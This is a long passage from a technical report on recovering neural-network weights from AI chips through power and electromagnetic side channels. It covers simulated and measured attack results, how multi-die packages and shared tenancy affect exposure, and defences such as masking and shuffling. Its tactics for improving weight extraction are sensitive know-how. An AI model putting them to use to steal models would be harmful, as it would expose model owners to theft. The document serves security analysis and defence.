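Qaiss and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing each weight in the small network with its closest neighbours. For about a quarter of inputs, a weight and its neighbour gave the same product after rounding. The stored totals were the same about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and almost every time for weights late in a long sum, because the total tends to grow as the network adds more products. If the products are as often positive as negative, a total of 2,048 of them is typically about 45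 times as large as a single product. The small network has sums of this length in its seventh layer, which was one of the slowest to recover.

AES does not have this problem because it never rounds, and its substitution table scrambles values in a way that makes nearly correct key guesses easier to rule out. Cryptographers design ciphers to scramble values as much as possible, whereas multiplication and addition scramble them much less.

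Low diffusion also makes some very different weights look alike. Halving a half-precision number usually changes only its exponent, the part that records its scale. For the first weight in a sum, Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct value with the most convincing wrong value that differed only in its exponent. In at least 98 per cent of cases, the two products had the same number of set bits or differed by one. These small differences were enough for the noise-free observer to find the right weight, but they would be hard to detect in a noisy trace. Fillo and colleagues had the same problem on a real microcontroller.

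Reversing the signs of all the weights in a sum has a similar effect if none of the inputs are negative. Every total changes sign, but the number of flipped bits stays almost the same. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the copy of the small network was less accurate than with 5,000 because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights for one of the ten categories. An attacker with a few labelled pictures could correct the signs after noticing that the copy always got this category wrong.

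### Less variety in the deeper layers

Correlation analysis needs values that vary. If an input to a layer never changes, every guess about its weight fits the traces equally well.

A cipher's output should look random whatever the message is, so the values inside it vary a great deal. An image classifier, by contrast, should give the same answer for pictures of a hundred different dogs, so its later layers discard most of what distinguishes the pictures. Many networks also apply ReLU after each layer, which sets negative values to zero and reduces the variety further.

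Some weights in VGG-11's second-to-last layer only multiply zeros, so no observer can recover them, but they also have no effect on the network's output. This is one reason the copy could match the original's accuracy of 92.78 per cent even though many of its weights in that layer were wrong.

Depth alone did not determine how hard a layer was to recover. In the small network, the attack soon recovered the last layer without errors, and it improved faster on the third and fifth layers than on the second and fourth.

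Pictures of random noise also led to more errors than real photographs in nearly every layer. Qaiss and colleagues think this is because real photographs produce more varied values deep inside the network. An attacker would therefore do better with pictures like those the model normally handles.

Earlier experiments often used networks with random weights, and it was unclear whether trained ones would be easier or harder to attack. Qaiss and colleagues tried two kinds of random weights in the small network. The values grew beyond the largest number that half precision can store with one kind, and shrank towards zero with the other. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, but it got much further into the trained network. Random weights may therefore be adequate for studying attacks on the first layer or two, but not on later layers.

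### How errors carry forward

Because the attack uses each recovered weight to find the next, one mistake could in principle make all the later weights wrong. In the noise-free simulation, the effects of small mistakes usually disappeared. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a sum by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 per cent of the running totals matched their original values within a few steps. Rounding hides small errors from the observer, but it also limits their effect.

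Some errors also disappear between layers, because ReLU turns both the correct value and the wrong one into zero if both are negative. But steps that combine many values, such as convolutions, increased the share of wrong values. The copies could still tolerate many small errors, so a working copy took far fewer traces than an exact one.

### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues next added random noise to the simulated counts for the small network, and they describe that noise by its standard deviation in bits. For comparison, the number of flipped bits in a 16-bit value typically varies by about two bits from one input to the next.

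Making a working copy took 5,000 traces without noise, about 200,000 with 4 bits of noise, and about 400,000 with 8 bits. With 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough. The researchers describe this growth as exponential, but three noise levels are too few to establish that.

They then estimated the noise in a real attack, using the results from *BarraCUDA* by Horvath and colleagues. They could not calculate it directly, so they increased the simulated noise until their attack succeeded about as often as the real one. This gave 850 bits, several hundred times the variation in the signal. For this comparison, they followed *BarraCUDA* in using random weights and in giving the observer the correct earlier weights at every step, which a real attacker would not have. The simulated attack then found 85.76 per cent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39 per cent of the 288 in the second.

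Finally, they tested a trained version of the same network, EfficientNet-B0, with realistic pictures, and the observer had to rely on the weights already recovered. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74 per cent of the second layer's. If the second figure refers to the same 288 weights, the attack got five of them right. In a similar test on the small network, it recovered 38.3 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly.

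These are the most realistic figures available for extracting a trained network layer by layer, but the trained weights, the pictures and the observer's reliance on earlier answers all changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop from 85.76 to 33.9 per cent. The percentages also count only exact matches, so many of the other weights could have been close. The researchers do not report how accurate a copy with these weights would be, but the near-total failure in the second layer suggests that the errors in the first were too large to fade.

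More traces would help, but a rough estimate suggests the attack might need 4.5 billion recordings for a network with only 550,000 weights. By the inverse-square rule, reducing the noise from 850 bits to 8 takes about 11,000 recordings per trace, and the attack needs 400,000 traces at 8 bits. *BarraCUDA* collected about 2 million recordings a day from the Jetson Nano. At that rate, 4.5 billion would take about six years, even with a probe right next to the chip.

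### Many multipliers working at once

The simulated observer sees each running total separately. A real accelerator updates many totals at once, and a measurement of the whole chip's power combines them.

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, from January 2026, reports simulations and measurements of this effect in a row of multipliers that all receive the same input. Each multiplier has its own 8-bit integer weight and its own running total. In a noise-free simulation, the correct weight stopped giving the best fit to the total power once about 15 multipliers worked in parallel.

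The measurements were less favourable to the attacker. The researchers built the multipliers on an FPGA and ran it at only 1 megahertz, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the supply line would blur successive steps together. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces were enough to find its first two weights as a pair, though the correct pair had a correlation of 0.79 and the best wrong pair 0.77. With eight multipliers, the researchers could not reliably find any weight from 100,000 traces.

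In a neural network accelerator, the power use of every multiplier depends on the same input, so the combined signal can resemble the prediction for a wrong weight more closely than the prediction for the right one. Collecting more traces reduces ordinary noise but does not correct this error. When a chip encrypts several pieces of data in parallel, by contrast, each part works on different data, so the unrelated activity averages out over many traces.

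The limit of 15 depends on how the accelerator distributes its work. In the grid that Yoshida and colleagues attacked, the multipliers worked on different inputs, so their activity did average out, and the researchers recovered all nine weights. A GPU's Tensor Cores multiply each weight by many inputs at once, which strengthens the signal from that weight, and Horvath and colleagues recovered 288 eight-bit weights from them in *Kraken*. They also used a probe that picked up only part of the chip, which the January study leaves out. That study suggests that an attacker would need such a probe for larger arrays, and that on the FPGA it tested, the probe would have to isolate four multipliers or fewer.

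A neighbouring chiplet that senses the shared power supply cannot isolate four multipliers, and an AI chip has many thousands of multipliers rather than eight.

### What makes the observer's task easier

Thieves can also benefit from a partial copy. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered correctly and trained the rest on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy. They could usually tell where to stop, because once recovery began to fail, the correlation for the best guess no longer stood out clearly from the others.

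An attacker can also use a working copy to attack the original. Copies of the small network made from 5,000 traces were about as good as an exact replica for designing altered pictures that would fool the original.

Image-recognition networks reuse each weight at many positions in the picture, so an observer can also choose to measure a weight at a position where the input varies more. With 40,000 traces, Qaiss and colleagues could not copy VGG-11 when they observed every weight at the same position, but they succeeded when they chose a position with varied inputs for each weight.

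Weights also stay the same for much longer than most encryption keys. Two computers can agree on a new key for every session, but a company may run the same model for months, which gives an observer more time to collect traces.

If a developer has adapted a public model with LoRA, only the small set of additional weights is secret. The attacker can calculate most of each layer's inputs from the public weights, so there is less reason to recover the layers in order and fewer errors carry forward. But developers can also merge the additional weights into the public ones, which changes many weights slightly. The attacker would then have to distinguish each weight from nearby values, which rounding makes difficult.

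### Do these results apply to current AI chips?

Qaiss and colleagues studied only image classifiers and assumed the observer already knew the network's structure. They also left out the settings of the layers that rescale values between other layers, which a real attacker would need. These simplifications make the simulated attack easier than a real one.

They think their methods are unlikely to work on large language models, which are much deeper (GPT-3 has 96 layers). However, the loss of variety in deep layers could be less severe in a language model, because its output is one of perhaps 100,000 tokens instead of one of ten categories. Nobody appears to have tested this.

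Half precision may have made the simulated attack harder than a real one. Data-centre GPUs can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total in 32 bits, and Horvath and colleagues found that an RTX 4090 does this when it runs Llama 3.2 1B. Near 8, the numbers a 32-bit total can store are about 0.000001 apart, so 8.09998 and 8.10004 would no longer round to the same value.

But these chips add many products in a single step. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out how 11 types of GPU do this by feeding them carefully chosen numbers, then checked their conclusions against millions of random inputs. The H100, H200 and B200 data-centre GPUs add 16 half-precision products at once. Each stored total depends on 16 new weights, so an observer who doesn't control the inputs can't test the weights one at a time. This may be a greater obstacle than rounding on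 current GPUs.

Developers increasingly run models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, which save memory and time. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer formats may be easier to attack, but leave them to future work. One reason to expect this is that integer totals are exact as long as they fit in the register, so two different weights give different totals for any nonzero input. Another is that there are only 256 possible 8-bit weights. Some ambiguity remains for the first weight in a sum, because doubling a positive integer shifts its bits without changing how many are set. For example, with a positive input, weights of 3 and 6 give totals with the same number of set bits.

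The 8-bit floating-point formats involve rounding, but the weights they can represent are much further apart. In the more precise of the two common versions, the value closest to 0.1 is 0.1016, and the next one up is 0.1094. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the H100's dedicated 8-bit circuits keep only 13 binary digits after the point when they add products, compared with 25 on the newer B200. Even with 13 digits, totals near 8 are spaced about 0.001 apart, so the two weights would give different totals. But both chips add 32 of these products at once, so testing weights individually would be harder still.

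*Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-bit format with only 15 values: zero, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each nonzero magnitude is at least a third larger than the one before, so rounding should rarely hide the difference between neighbours. Each group of 16 or 32 weights is also multiplied by a shared scale, which an attacker would also have to find.

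According to Horvath and colleagues, such scales give the attacker a little information without extra effort. Software commonly sets the scale so that the largest weight in a group gets the largest available value, which means at least one weight in each group is probably 6 or −6. For a group of 16, this rules out only about a tenth of the possible combinations.

It is less clear how the chips add 4-bit products. Khattak and Mikaitis did not test 4-bit formats, and *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that NVIDIA does not document the precision of the additions on the B200 and its successor, the B300. If the chips add 32 products at once, as the B200 does with 8-bit numbers, each total could come from about $4 \times 10^{37}$ combinations of weights.

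The success of 4-bit models is further evidence that approximate weights can be enough. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers lowered its scores by 1 per cent or less. An attacker's errors could do more damage than rounding, because they might include reversed signs or weights wrong by a factor of two.

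## Evidence from AI packages in use

Searches up to December 2026 found no published measurement in which one die of a data-centre AI package read a model's weights or activations from another. The closest evidence comes from multi-die FPGAs, where a cooperating sender sent messages between dies and a small neural network leaked the rough outline of a handwritten digit. The makers of AI packages may have run unpublished tests. Their public documents describe the dies, the ways customers can share them and some of the protections.

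### Three current packages

NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU has two compute dies, each about as large as chip-printing machines allow. The dies share a cache, and programs use them as a single processor. AMD divides its MI455X, introduced in 2026, into more and smaller pieces. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that AMD bonds four compute dies directly on top of each of two larger dies, which hold cache memory and connect the other parts. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes a package with two compute chiplets. Each chiplet has its own memory, and programs use the two as separate devices.

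| | NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | AMD MI455X | Google Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 8, stacked in two groups of four | 2 |
| Other logic dies | None listed | 2 for cache and internal links, 2 for input/output | Probably 3 for input/output |
| Memory | 8 stacks, 288 GB | 12 stacks, 432 GB | 8 stacks, 192 GB |
| Power | Up to 1,400 watts | Not stated | Roughly 1,100 watts (estimate) |
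| Smallest share for one customer | One of seven partitions | One compute die | Four whole packages |

Some of the Ironwood entries are less certain. TechRadar's *Google's most powerful supercomputer ever has a combined memory of 1.77PB* (2025) reports eight memory stacks, based on a talk by Google. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* inferred the input/output dies from a photograph. The power estimate comes from *Google Unveils Ironwood, Its Seventh-Generation Tensor Processing Unit for LLMs, Gen AI*, which quotes Google as saying that 9,216 chips span "nearly 10MW". That is about 1,085 watts per chip, but the total seems to include the network between the chips.

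AMD's paper gives no power figure for the MI455X. The MI355X, its predecessor, is rated at 1,400 watts, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025 AMD Boosts Infinity Fabric* (2025). NVIDIA has also described a newer GPU, Rubin, with two compute dies and 288 GB of faster memory, but without giving a power figure.

Current packages may therefore already draw nearly 2,000 amperes, the level Zahner and colleagues expected by 2028, although part of their power goes to memory, which runs at a different voltage.

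The published details of power delivery mostly cover the parts outside the package. AMD's racks bring 50 volts to each tray of four GPUs, which regulators must then reduce to the voltage the dies need. None of these documents states whether the compute dies in a package share a supply rail, which is probably the most important missing fact for judging what a neighbouring die could sense. In the MI455X, the dies in each group of four probably share at least part of the supply path, because current for a stacked die normally passes through the die beneath it.

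AMD's stacking also resembles the simulation by Di Natale and colleagues more closely than a side-by-side package does, because it puts two active dies in direct contact. But the die under each group of compute dies is AMD's own and already carries those compute dies' data.

### Who could control a neighbouring die

Blackwell Ultra has two adjacent NVIDIA compute dies that normally work on the same job and can access the same memory. An attacker who took full control of one die could probably read the model from that memory, so a side channel would add little.

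The same is true of the memory stacks, which specialist memory companies make. A malicious stack would already store the weights, so it would not need to infer them from power use. The weights are probably unencrypted there, since ksayid's *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes, describes everything in the GPU's protected memory as plain text. An input/output die carries the weights when the operator loads the model, though they may be encrypted at that point.

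A side channel matters more when a die has no legitimate access to the model. Examples would be the communication chiplet that Di Natale and colleagues imagined and a compute die rented to another customer. Optical dies, which convert electrical signals to light, could also qualify, but none of the three packages appears to have one. NVIDIA puts optical parts in the package of a network switch, and AMD connects its GPUs to their switches with copper cables.

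UCIe, an open standard for connecting chiplets from different companies, could make chiplets from outside suppliers more common. Vashistha and colleagues found that its first version, released in 2022, did not cover how to secure a package, though later versions may differ. NVIDIA, AMD and Google do not mention third-party compute or input/output chiplets in their descriptions of these packages.

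Several companies may contribute to a package that carries one maker's name. In *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs*, Halder and Ray list suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, foundries (the factories that make the dies), interposer makers and assembly firms as possible sources of malicious changes. They also argue that power analysis becomes more feasible when several dies share tight power rails. They infer this from the design of such packages, which doesn't show how strong the signal would be.

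How an attacker gains control of a die determines which protections apply. A die could be manufactured with malicious circuits that its designer did not intend. Vashistha and colleagues point out that only the firm that designed a chiplet can check it properly, while the foundry has its full layout. NVIDIA and AMD design their own compute dies, which puts them in a better position than a buyer of third-party chiplets, but outside foundries make those dies.

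Start-up checks address a different problem, compromised firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a circuit on the GPU checks a key built into the chip and allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. Once loaded, the firmware cannot be changed until the next reset. AMD describes a similar check for the MI455X. These measures make it hard to replace the firmware, but an attacker might still find a flaw in a genuine version. The checks might also miss extra circuits, because a die with them could still hold the right key and run the right firmware.

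Outsiders have few ways to verify any of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the public information about NVIDIA's system as "fragmented and incomplete". The system's only open-source component is the part of the driver that runs in the operating system. The researchers experimented on this part and made educated guesses about others. They reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA.

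### Can customers share a package?

A tenant is a customer who runs software on rented hardware and cannot change the firmware or the circuits. Tenants are the least powerful kind of neighbour but the most numerous, so it matters whether providers put more than one in the same package.

The hardware allows this in two of the three packages. NVIDIA says an administrator can divide Blackwell Ultra into up to seven partitions for "secure multi-tenancy". With seven partitions on two dies, some tenants would have to share a die, putting them even closer together than tenants on separate dies.

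AMD's design is closer to the case where an attacker on one die spies on another. An operator can divide the MI455X into two, four or eight partitions at startup. With eight, each virtual machine (a simulated computer that one customer controls) gets one compute die and 54 GB of memory. Eight customers could therefore share a package, each with their own compute die.

Two cloud customers' virtual machines cannot run in the same package of Google's Ironwood, because each Ironwood virtual machine has four packages and takes up the whole host computer.

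Even if a package supports partitions, cloud companies may not rent them to unrelated customers. NVIDIA and AMD do not say which companies do so with these GPUs.

Customers who share a package are likely to be running smaller models, because the largest models would normally fill several whole packages. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, more than all the memory in an MI455X. AMD's smallest partition could hold at most about 108 billion 4-bit weights, and fewer in practice because the model also needs memory for activations.

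Many people share a package less directly, by sending prompts to the same hosted model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. People who only send prompts cannot use the GPU as a sensor, because they do not run their own programs on it. They see only the answers and how long they take to arrive.

### What each party can measure

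The company that runs the machines can see the most. NVIDIA's software can read a GPU's power use and health and limit its power, and NVIDIA's management system analyses thousands of signals from each rack. AMD's racks also report power and temperature. Staff with access to the building could in principle also take measurements with their own instruments.

Google gives more information to customers who reserve hardware in a mode called All Capacity than to other customers, letting them see the hardware's layout, health and utilization. Google does not mention power readings in its description of this mode.

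Tenants on NVIDIA hardware have less access when they use confidential computing, which protects data from other customers and the provider. In this mode, the H100 (an earlier NVIDIA GPU) switches off all its performance counters, which record activity inside the chip. NVIDIA also blocks some developer tools, including Nsight Systems, which is used to study how a program runs.

It is unclear whether a tenant with one partition can read the power use of the whole package. If so, the readings might reveal something about the structure of a neighbour's model, as in DeepTheft, but probably not its weights. To detect finer detail, a tenant would probably need a fast voltage sensor, and none of the makers describes one that tenants can read.

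### What confidential computing covers

A customer who uses confidential computing can check the machine before handing over secrets. NVIDIA's service compares signed reports from the GPU and CPU with known good versions of the hardware and software. If they match, the customer can release secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. Encryption then protects data on the links between chips.

NVIDIA writes that side-channel and physical attacks "can still happen" on machines that use only ordinary virtualisation, and it presents confidential computing as a way to process data securely. Nertney and Mandakolathur's chapter on threats has separate entries for side-channel attacks and performance counters.

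The term "side channel" includes both a program inferring another program's activity from performance counters and a person measuring electromagnetic emissions with a probe. Switching off the counters prevents only the first.

NVIDIA also mentions physical attacks, mainly on connections. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that encrypting the link between CPU and GPU helps protect it against physical attacks, such as tapping its wires. In its H100 white paper, NVIDIA separates in-scope threats from out-of-scope ones. According to ksayid's notes, opening the package or probing the memory inside it is out of scope.

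The GPU's circuits have to multiply unencrypted weights and activations, so their power use depends on those values. Encrypting the links and checking the firmware do not remove this signal.

NVIDIA's strongest claim is that models and prompts on its Vera Rubin racks, which contain 72 Rubin GPUs each, are protected from the cloud provider's infrastructure as well as from other tenants. The provider's staff are best placed to measure a GPU's power or electromagnetic field, but the protections NVIDIA describes are encrypted links and checks on hardware and software. Searches found no statement from NVIDIA, AMD or Google that confidential computing prevents such measurements, so customers should not assume that it does.

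AMD says the MI455X's protected mode keeps data in the system confidential, but its paper does not mention side channels. Google's Ironwood page does not discuss confidential computing.

### How the signal differs from the one in the experiments

Blackwell Ultra can draw roughly 100 to 300 times as much power as the Jetson boards on which researchers recovered weights, mostly because it does more work at once.

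According to AMD, the MI455X can perform up to 40 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, with a clock speed of up to 2.4 gigahertz. That is almost 17 million operations per clock cycle, or about 8 million multiplications if each comes with an addition. Each compute die would perform about a million multiplications per cycle.

If a million products contributed equally and independently to the power signal, an observer who could predict only one of them would keep a thousandth of the correlation, by the formula of Brier and colleagues. The observer would need about a million times as many traces as if the chip computed that product alone. This is a rough guide, because many of the products share an input, which can mislead the observer, or a weight, which can help.

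Batching, or processing many requests together, can therefore help or hinder an attacker. The GPU multiplies each weight by numbers from every request in the batch, which strengthens that weight's effect on the signal. An observer who knows all the inputs can exploit this, but an ordinary user knows only their own. With 256 similar requests in a batch, someone who could predict the results for only one would get a sixteenth of the correlation and need 256 times as many traces as someone who could predict them all. Batching with strangers' prompts therefore offers some protection against another user, but none against an operator who sends every request. It also makes one user's activations harder to distinguish from everyone else's.

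In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's many specialised sub-networks, so a given weight might not be used in every run. Traces from runs that do not use the weight would add only noise. Large models are also spread over several packages, so an observer inside one package could learn about only part of the model.

Layers may also be harder to separate. NVIDIA says that on Rubin, a step can begin as soon as some of its input is ready, before the previous step has finished. NVIDIA made this change to reduce idle time, but it could also blur the pauses that marked layer boundaries on earlier GPUs.

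The effect of capacitors is harder to predict. Capacitors on the circuit board greatly hindered the attack by Schellenberg and colleagues, but Tony Nguyen of Mixel told Semiconductor Engineering that they do less to smooth fast changes inside a multi-die package because they are too far from the circuits. Javier DeLaCruz of Arm said in the same article that designers therefore have to put capacitors and regulators in the interposer or the package. Components placed there could suppress fast signals between dies very effectively, but Nguyen and Andy Heinig of the research institute Fraunhofer IIS said that multi-die designs make it harder to fit enough capacitors. Whether a data-dependent signal reaches a neighbouring die may depend on where the maker put the capacitors.

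A large package also has sources of noise that the small devices lacked. Marc Swinnen of Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that power can surge back and forth between parts of a multi-die system about a hundred times a second, which does not happen on a single chip. The links between dies add current spikes when they turn on and off to save energy, according to Kevin Donnelly of the chiplet company Eliyan.

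An observer outside the rack faces further obstacles. Rubin's power supplies store energy to smooth out sudden changes in demand, and NVIDIA says they lower 50-millisecond peaks by about 20 per cent compared with its earlier designs. The smoothing is meant to make better use of the available electricity and reduce strain on the grid, but it should also hide some of the GPUs' activity from someone measuring the rack's supply. It would do little to stop a neighbouring die from measuring the victim, because both are on the same side of the power supplies. Someone using an antenna would have to separate the emissions of 72 GPUs in one rack, while someone using a small probe would first have to get past the liquid cooling, which normally includes a metal plate over the package.

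The broadest patterns of activity may be easier to detect on an AI accelerator than on a small device, because the changes in load are much larger. NVIDIA says that the GPUs in a large training run move between phases together, causing power swings of megawatts, and that answering users' requests causes sharp bursts of demand. If a neighbouring die or tenant can sense the supply voltage at all, it could probably tell when a heavy job starts or stops, as the experiments with shared power supply units also suggested.

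## Tests of countermeasures

Confidential computing does not hide the power signal, so protecting a model against power and electromagnetic analysis requires other methods. Designers can change the computation so that the signal no longer correlates with the data, or change the circuits and the package so that less of the signal escapes. None of the tests described here used a multi-die AI accelerator. Researchers tested the neural-network defences on single chips and the package-level defences on chips running ciphers.

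### How researchers test a defence

The most direct test is to attack the protected chip and count the traces. But a failed attack may only mean that the researchers chose a poor leakage model, so they often run a more general check called test vector leakage assessment. They record some traces while the chip processes the same input every time and others while it processes random inputs. At each moment, they compare the averages of the two sets:

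$$t = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{v_A}{n_A} + \dfrac{v_B}{n_B}}}$$

Here $m_A$ and $v_A$ are the mean and variance of the signal for the fixed input, and $n_A$ is the number of traces. $m_B$, $v_B$ and $n_B$ are the same quantities for the random inputs. A t-score above 4.5 or below −4.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance, so it counts as evidence that the signal depends on the data.

A chip can fail the test without leaking enough for anyone to work out a secret. It can also pass and still be unsafe, partly because the score for a given leak grows with the square root of the number of traces. A chip that passes with a score of 4 on 10,000 traces would probably score about 13 on 100,000, and fail. The basic test also checks each moment separately, so it can miss leaks that appear only when an attacker combines measurements from several moments.

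Designers can run the same comparison on simulated traces before manufacture, while they can still change the chip. Accurate field simulation of a whole cipher circuit is too demanding, so *EM SCA White-box Analysis Based Reduced Leakage Cell Design and Pre-Silicon Evaluation* (Das, Nath and colleagues, 2022) presents a simplified method that uses standard design software. *Chip-Package System Level Countermeasure Methodologies against Side-Channel Leakage Problems* (Monta, 2024), a Kobe University thesis, found that simulated tests can also report false leaks. Packages with several chips are even harder to simulate. *Side-Channel Leakage Evaluation of Multi-Chip Cryptographic Modules* (Monta, Miki and colleagues) lists a simulation method for them as future work.

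### Masking

Masking splits each sensitive value into random parts, called shares, and computes on each share separately. Suppose a chip multiplies an input of 25 by a weight of 3, using 8-bit numbers that wrap around from 255 to 0. It picks a random number, say 200, as one share. The other share must then be 81, because 200 + 81 = 281, which wraps around to 25. The chip multiplies each share by 3 and gets 88 and 243 after wrapping. These add up to 331, which wraps around to 75, the correct answer. In the next run, the shares might be 13 and 12, so an attacker who knows the input is 25 still cannot predict which bits will be on the wires.

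The attacker can respond with a second-order attack, which combines measurements of both shares. Doubling the noise normally means an ordinary attack needs four times as many traces, while a second-order attack needs about 16 times as many. Masking should therefore help most where the signal is already faint, as it probably is on a neighbouring die.

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu's *MaskedNet* (2019) describes the first neural network hardware designed to resist power analysis. It ran a small binarised network on an FPGA. With masking disabled by turning off the random number generator, an attack recovered the correct weights from about 200 traces. With masking on, the same attack failed with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700. The design therefore raised the number of traces needed by an attacker who expects masking about 18-fold. These trace counts come from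 a low-noise laboratory board, and a noisier device would favour the masked design. Masking made the network take 2.3 times as long to run and use 2.7 times as many of the FPGA's basic logic blocks.

Neural networks also present a difficulty that most ciphers do not, because the sign of a share can reveal something about the input. Cipher arithmetic usually wraps around, as in the example above, but the weighted sums in this network did not. Without wrapping, subtracting a random number between 0 and 255 from an input above 128 gives a positive result about three times out of four. The researchers evened out the power use of the circuits that handle the sign, but could still detect a difference after about 40,000 traces.

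In *BoMaNet* (2020), the same researchers masked every operation, which meant building each addition from simple logic gates that work on shares. They report that the design withstood tests with 2 million traces and was 3.5 per cent slower than an unmasked version, but used 5.9 times the area. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), largely the same group added a light form of shuffling to make second-order attacks harder. Splitting values into more shares also helps, but the overhead of masking grows quadratically, according to *Double Strike* (2026).

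*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a masked accelerator on a custom 28-nanometre chip. Masking added 64 per cent to its area and multiplied its energy use by 5.5. Power and cooling limit how much work a data-centre package can do. If masking multiplied the energy use of its compute dies by the same factor, the package could do less than a fifth as much work at the same power.

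### Masking floating-point numbers

*MaskedNet* and *BoMaNet* use whole numbers, but many AI models use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent (the scale) and a mantissa (the digits). To multiply two of them, a chip multiplies the mantissas, which is fairly simple with shares that add up to the value. It then shifts and rounds the result. These steps depend on individual bits, so for them designers prefer shares that combine through exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The chip therefore has to convert between the two kinds of shares without revealing the value, and the conversions are slow. Addition also requires the chip to compare the exponents and shift one mantissa by a secret amount.

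The available measurements come from Falcon, a digital signature scheme that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. Chen and Chen (2024), in *Masking Floating-Point Number Multiplication and Addition of Falcon*, counted the clock cycles on a microcontroller that carries out these operations in software:

| Operation | No masking | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 308 | 7,134 | 36,388 |
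| Addition | 487 | 17,154 | 48,291 |

AI chips use much shorter numbers, so their overhead could be considerably smaller.

The two-share version passed the leakage test with 10,000 traces only after Chen and Chen rewrote parts of the program, and it failed with 100,000. They suspect that the processor sometimes combines the two shares unintentionally. If it writes one share over the other on the same wires, the number of bits that flip equals the number of set bits in the secret value, and the protection is momentarily lost. The three-share version passed with 100,000.

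Karabulut and Aysu, in *Masking FALCON's Floating-Point Multiplication in Hardware*, avoided this problem with a purpose-built circuit and found no first-order leakage in 10 million measurements. Depending on the design, the circuit took up 5 to 43 times the area of an unmasked multiplier and had 2 to 440 times lower throughput.

Masking only the multiplications may not be enough. In *When Masking Multiplication Isn't Enough*, Chen attacked versions of Falcon protected this way and recovered the key from about a thousand traces. The same weakness could affect neural networks, because the attacks on GPUs tested guesses about a weight against the running total, which is the result of an addition.

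### Shuffling and interchangeable weights

Shuffling randomizes the order of operations in each run. If a chip shuffles 16 multiplications, the one under attack occurs at a given moment in one run out of 16. The correlation at that moment falls to a sixteenth of its unshuffled value, so an attacker needs 256 times as many traces. The attacker can reduce this factor to about 16 by adding up the signal from all 16 moments.

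Shuffling needs fewer random numbers than masking and is easier to add to a design, but a chip that performs all its operations at once has no order to shuffle. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* therefore recommends shuffling for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at a time, and suggests that larger ones get some protection from their own noise. That protection is limited, since Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from a GPU's Tensor Cores in *Kraken*.

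Owners of finished chips have fewer options. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, protected an unmodified Google Edge TPU by training several interchangeable versions of each layer and choosing among them at random in each run. An attacker who averages many traces then gets a mixture of different weights.

One test protected the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, the network family that *BarraCUDA* attacked. With three versions of each layer, the highest t-scores fell by 71 per cent in the first layer and 49 per cent in the second. Because t-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces, an observer would need about 12 times as many traces to get the original score in the first layer and about four times as many in the second. Accuracy fell only from 87.4 to 87.1 per cent, but the network took more than three times as long to run.

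Kurian and colleagues write that the defence can bring the t-score below 4.5 for most of a network. This result comes from a two-layer network for handwritten digits, with eight versions of each layer and only 20,000 traces. Most of the second layer scored below 4.5, but the first still reached 42, because the defence does not hide the input. Their other tests on this network used 100,000 traces, which would raise a score of 4.5 to about 10.

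The tests measured t-scores but did not try to recover any weights. In convolutional layers, which make up most of EfficientNet, the chip computes every version in random order and keeps one result. Every version therefore affects every trace, and an attacker needs to recover only one. For these layers, the method may give little more protection than shuffling a few operations.

Defences that add less overhead than masking can also prove weak. MACPruning, presented in 2025, makes a chip randomly skip some of a picture's pixels and the calculations that depend on them, so the result is approximate. In January 2026, *Double Strike* reported breaking this kind of defence.

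### Circuits and power supply

Designers can also weaken the signal at its source. In an ordinary logic gate, the currents through the transistors all loop the same way, so their magnetic fields add up. Das and colleagues spread each gate over two rows in which the currents loop in opposite directions, so the fields partly cancel. In simulation, the field at a probe 100 micrometres above the circuit fell more than fivefold. If the noise stayed the same, an attacker would need at least 25 times as many traces. The new gates take up no extra area, but the method does not work for the smallest gates.

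This layout is meant for ciphers and protects only against someone who measures the magnetic field. The gates still draw the same current, so the layout would do little to stop a neighbouring die from sensing the supply voltage.

Balanced circuits use about the same power whatever data they process. *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* compares several designs for an accelerator that runs binarised networks inside its memory. Duplicating circuits to even out the numbers of set and flipped bits worked better than the traditional method, dual-rail logic, which pairs every wire with one that carries the opposite value.

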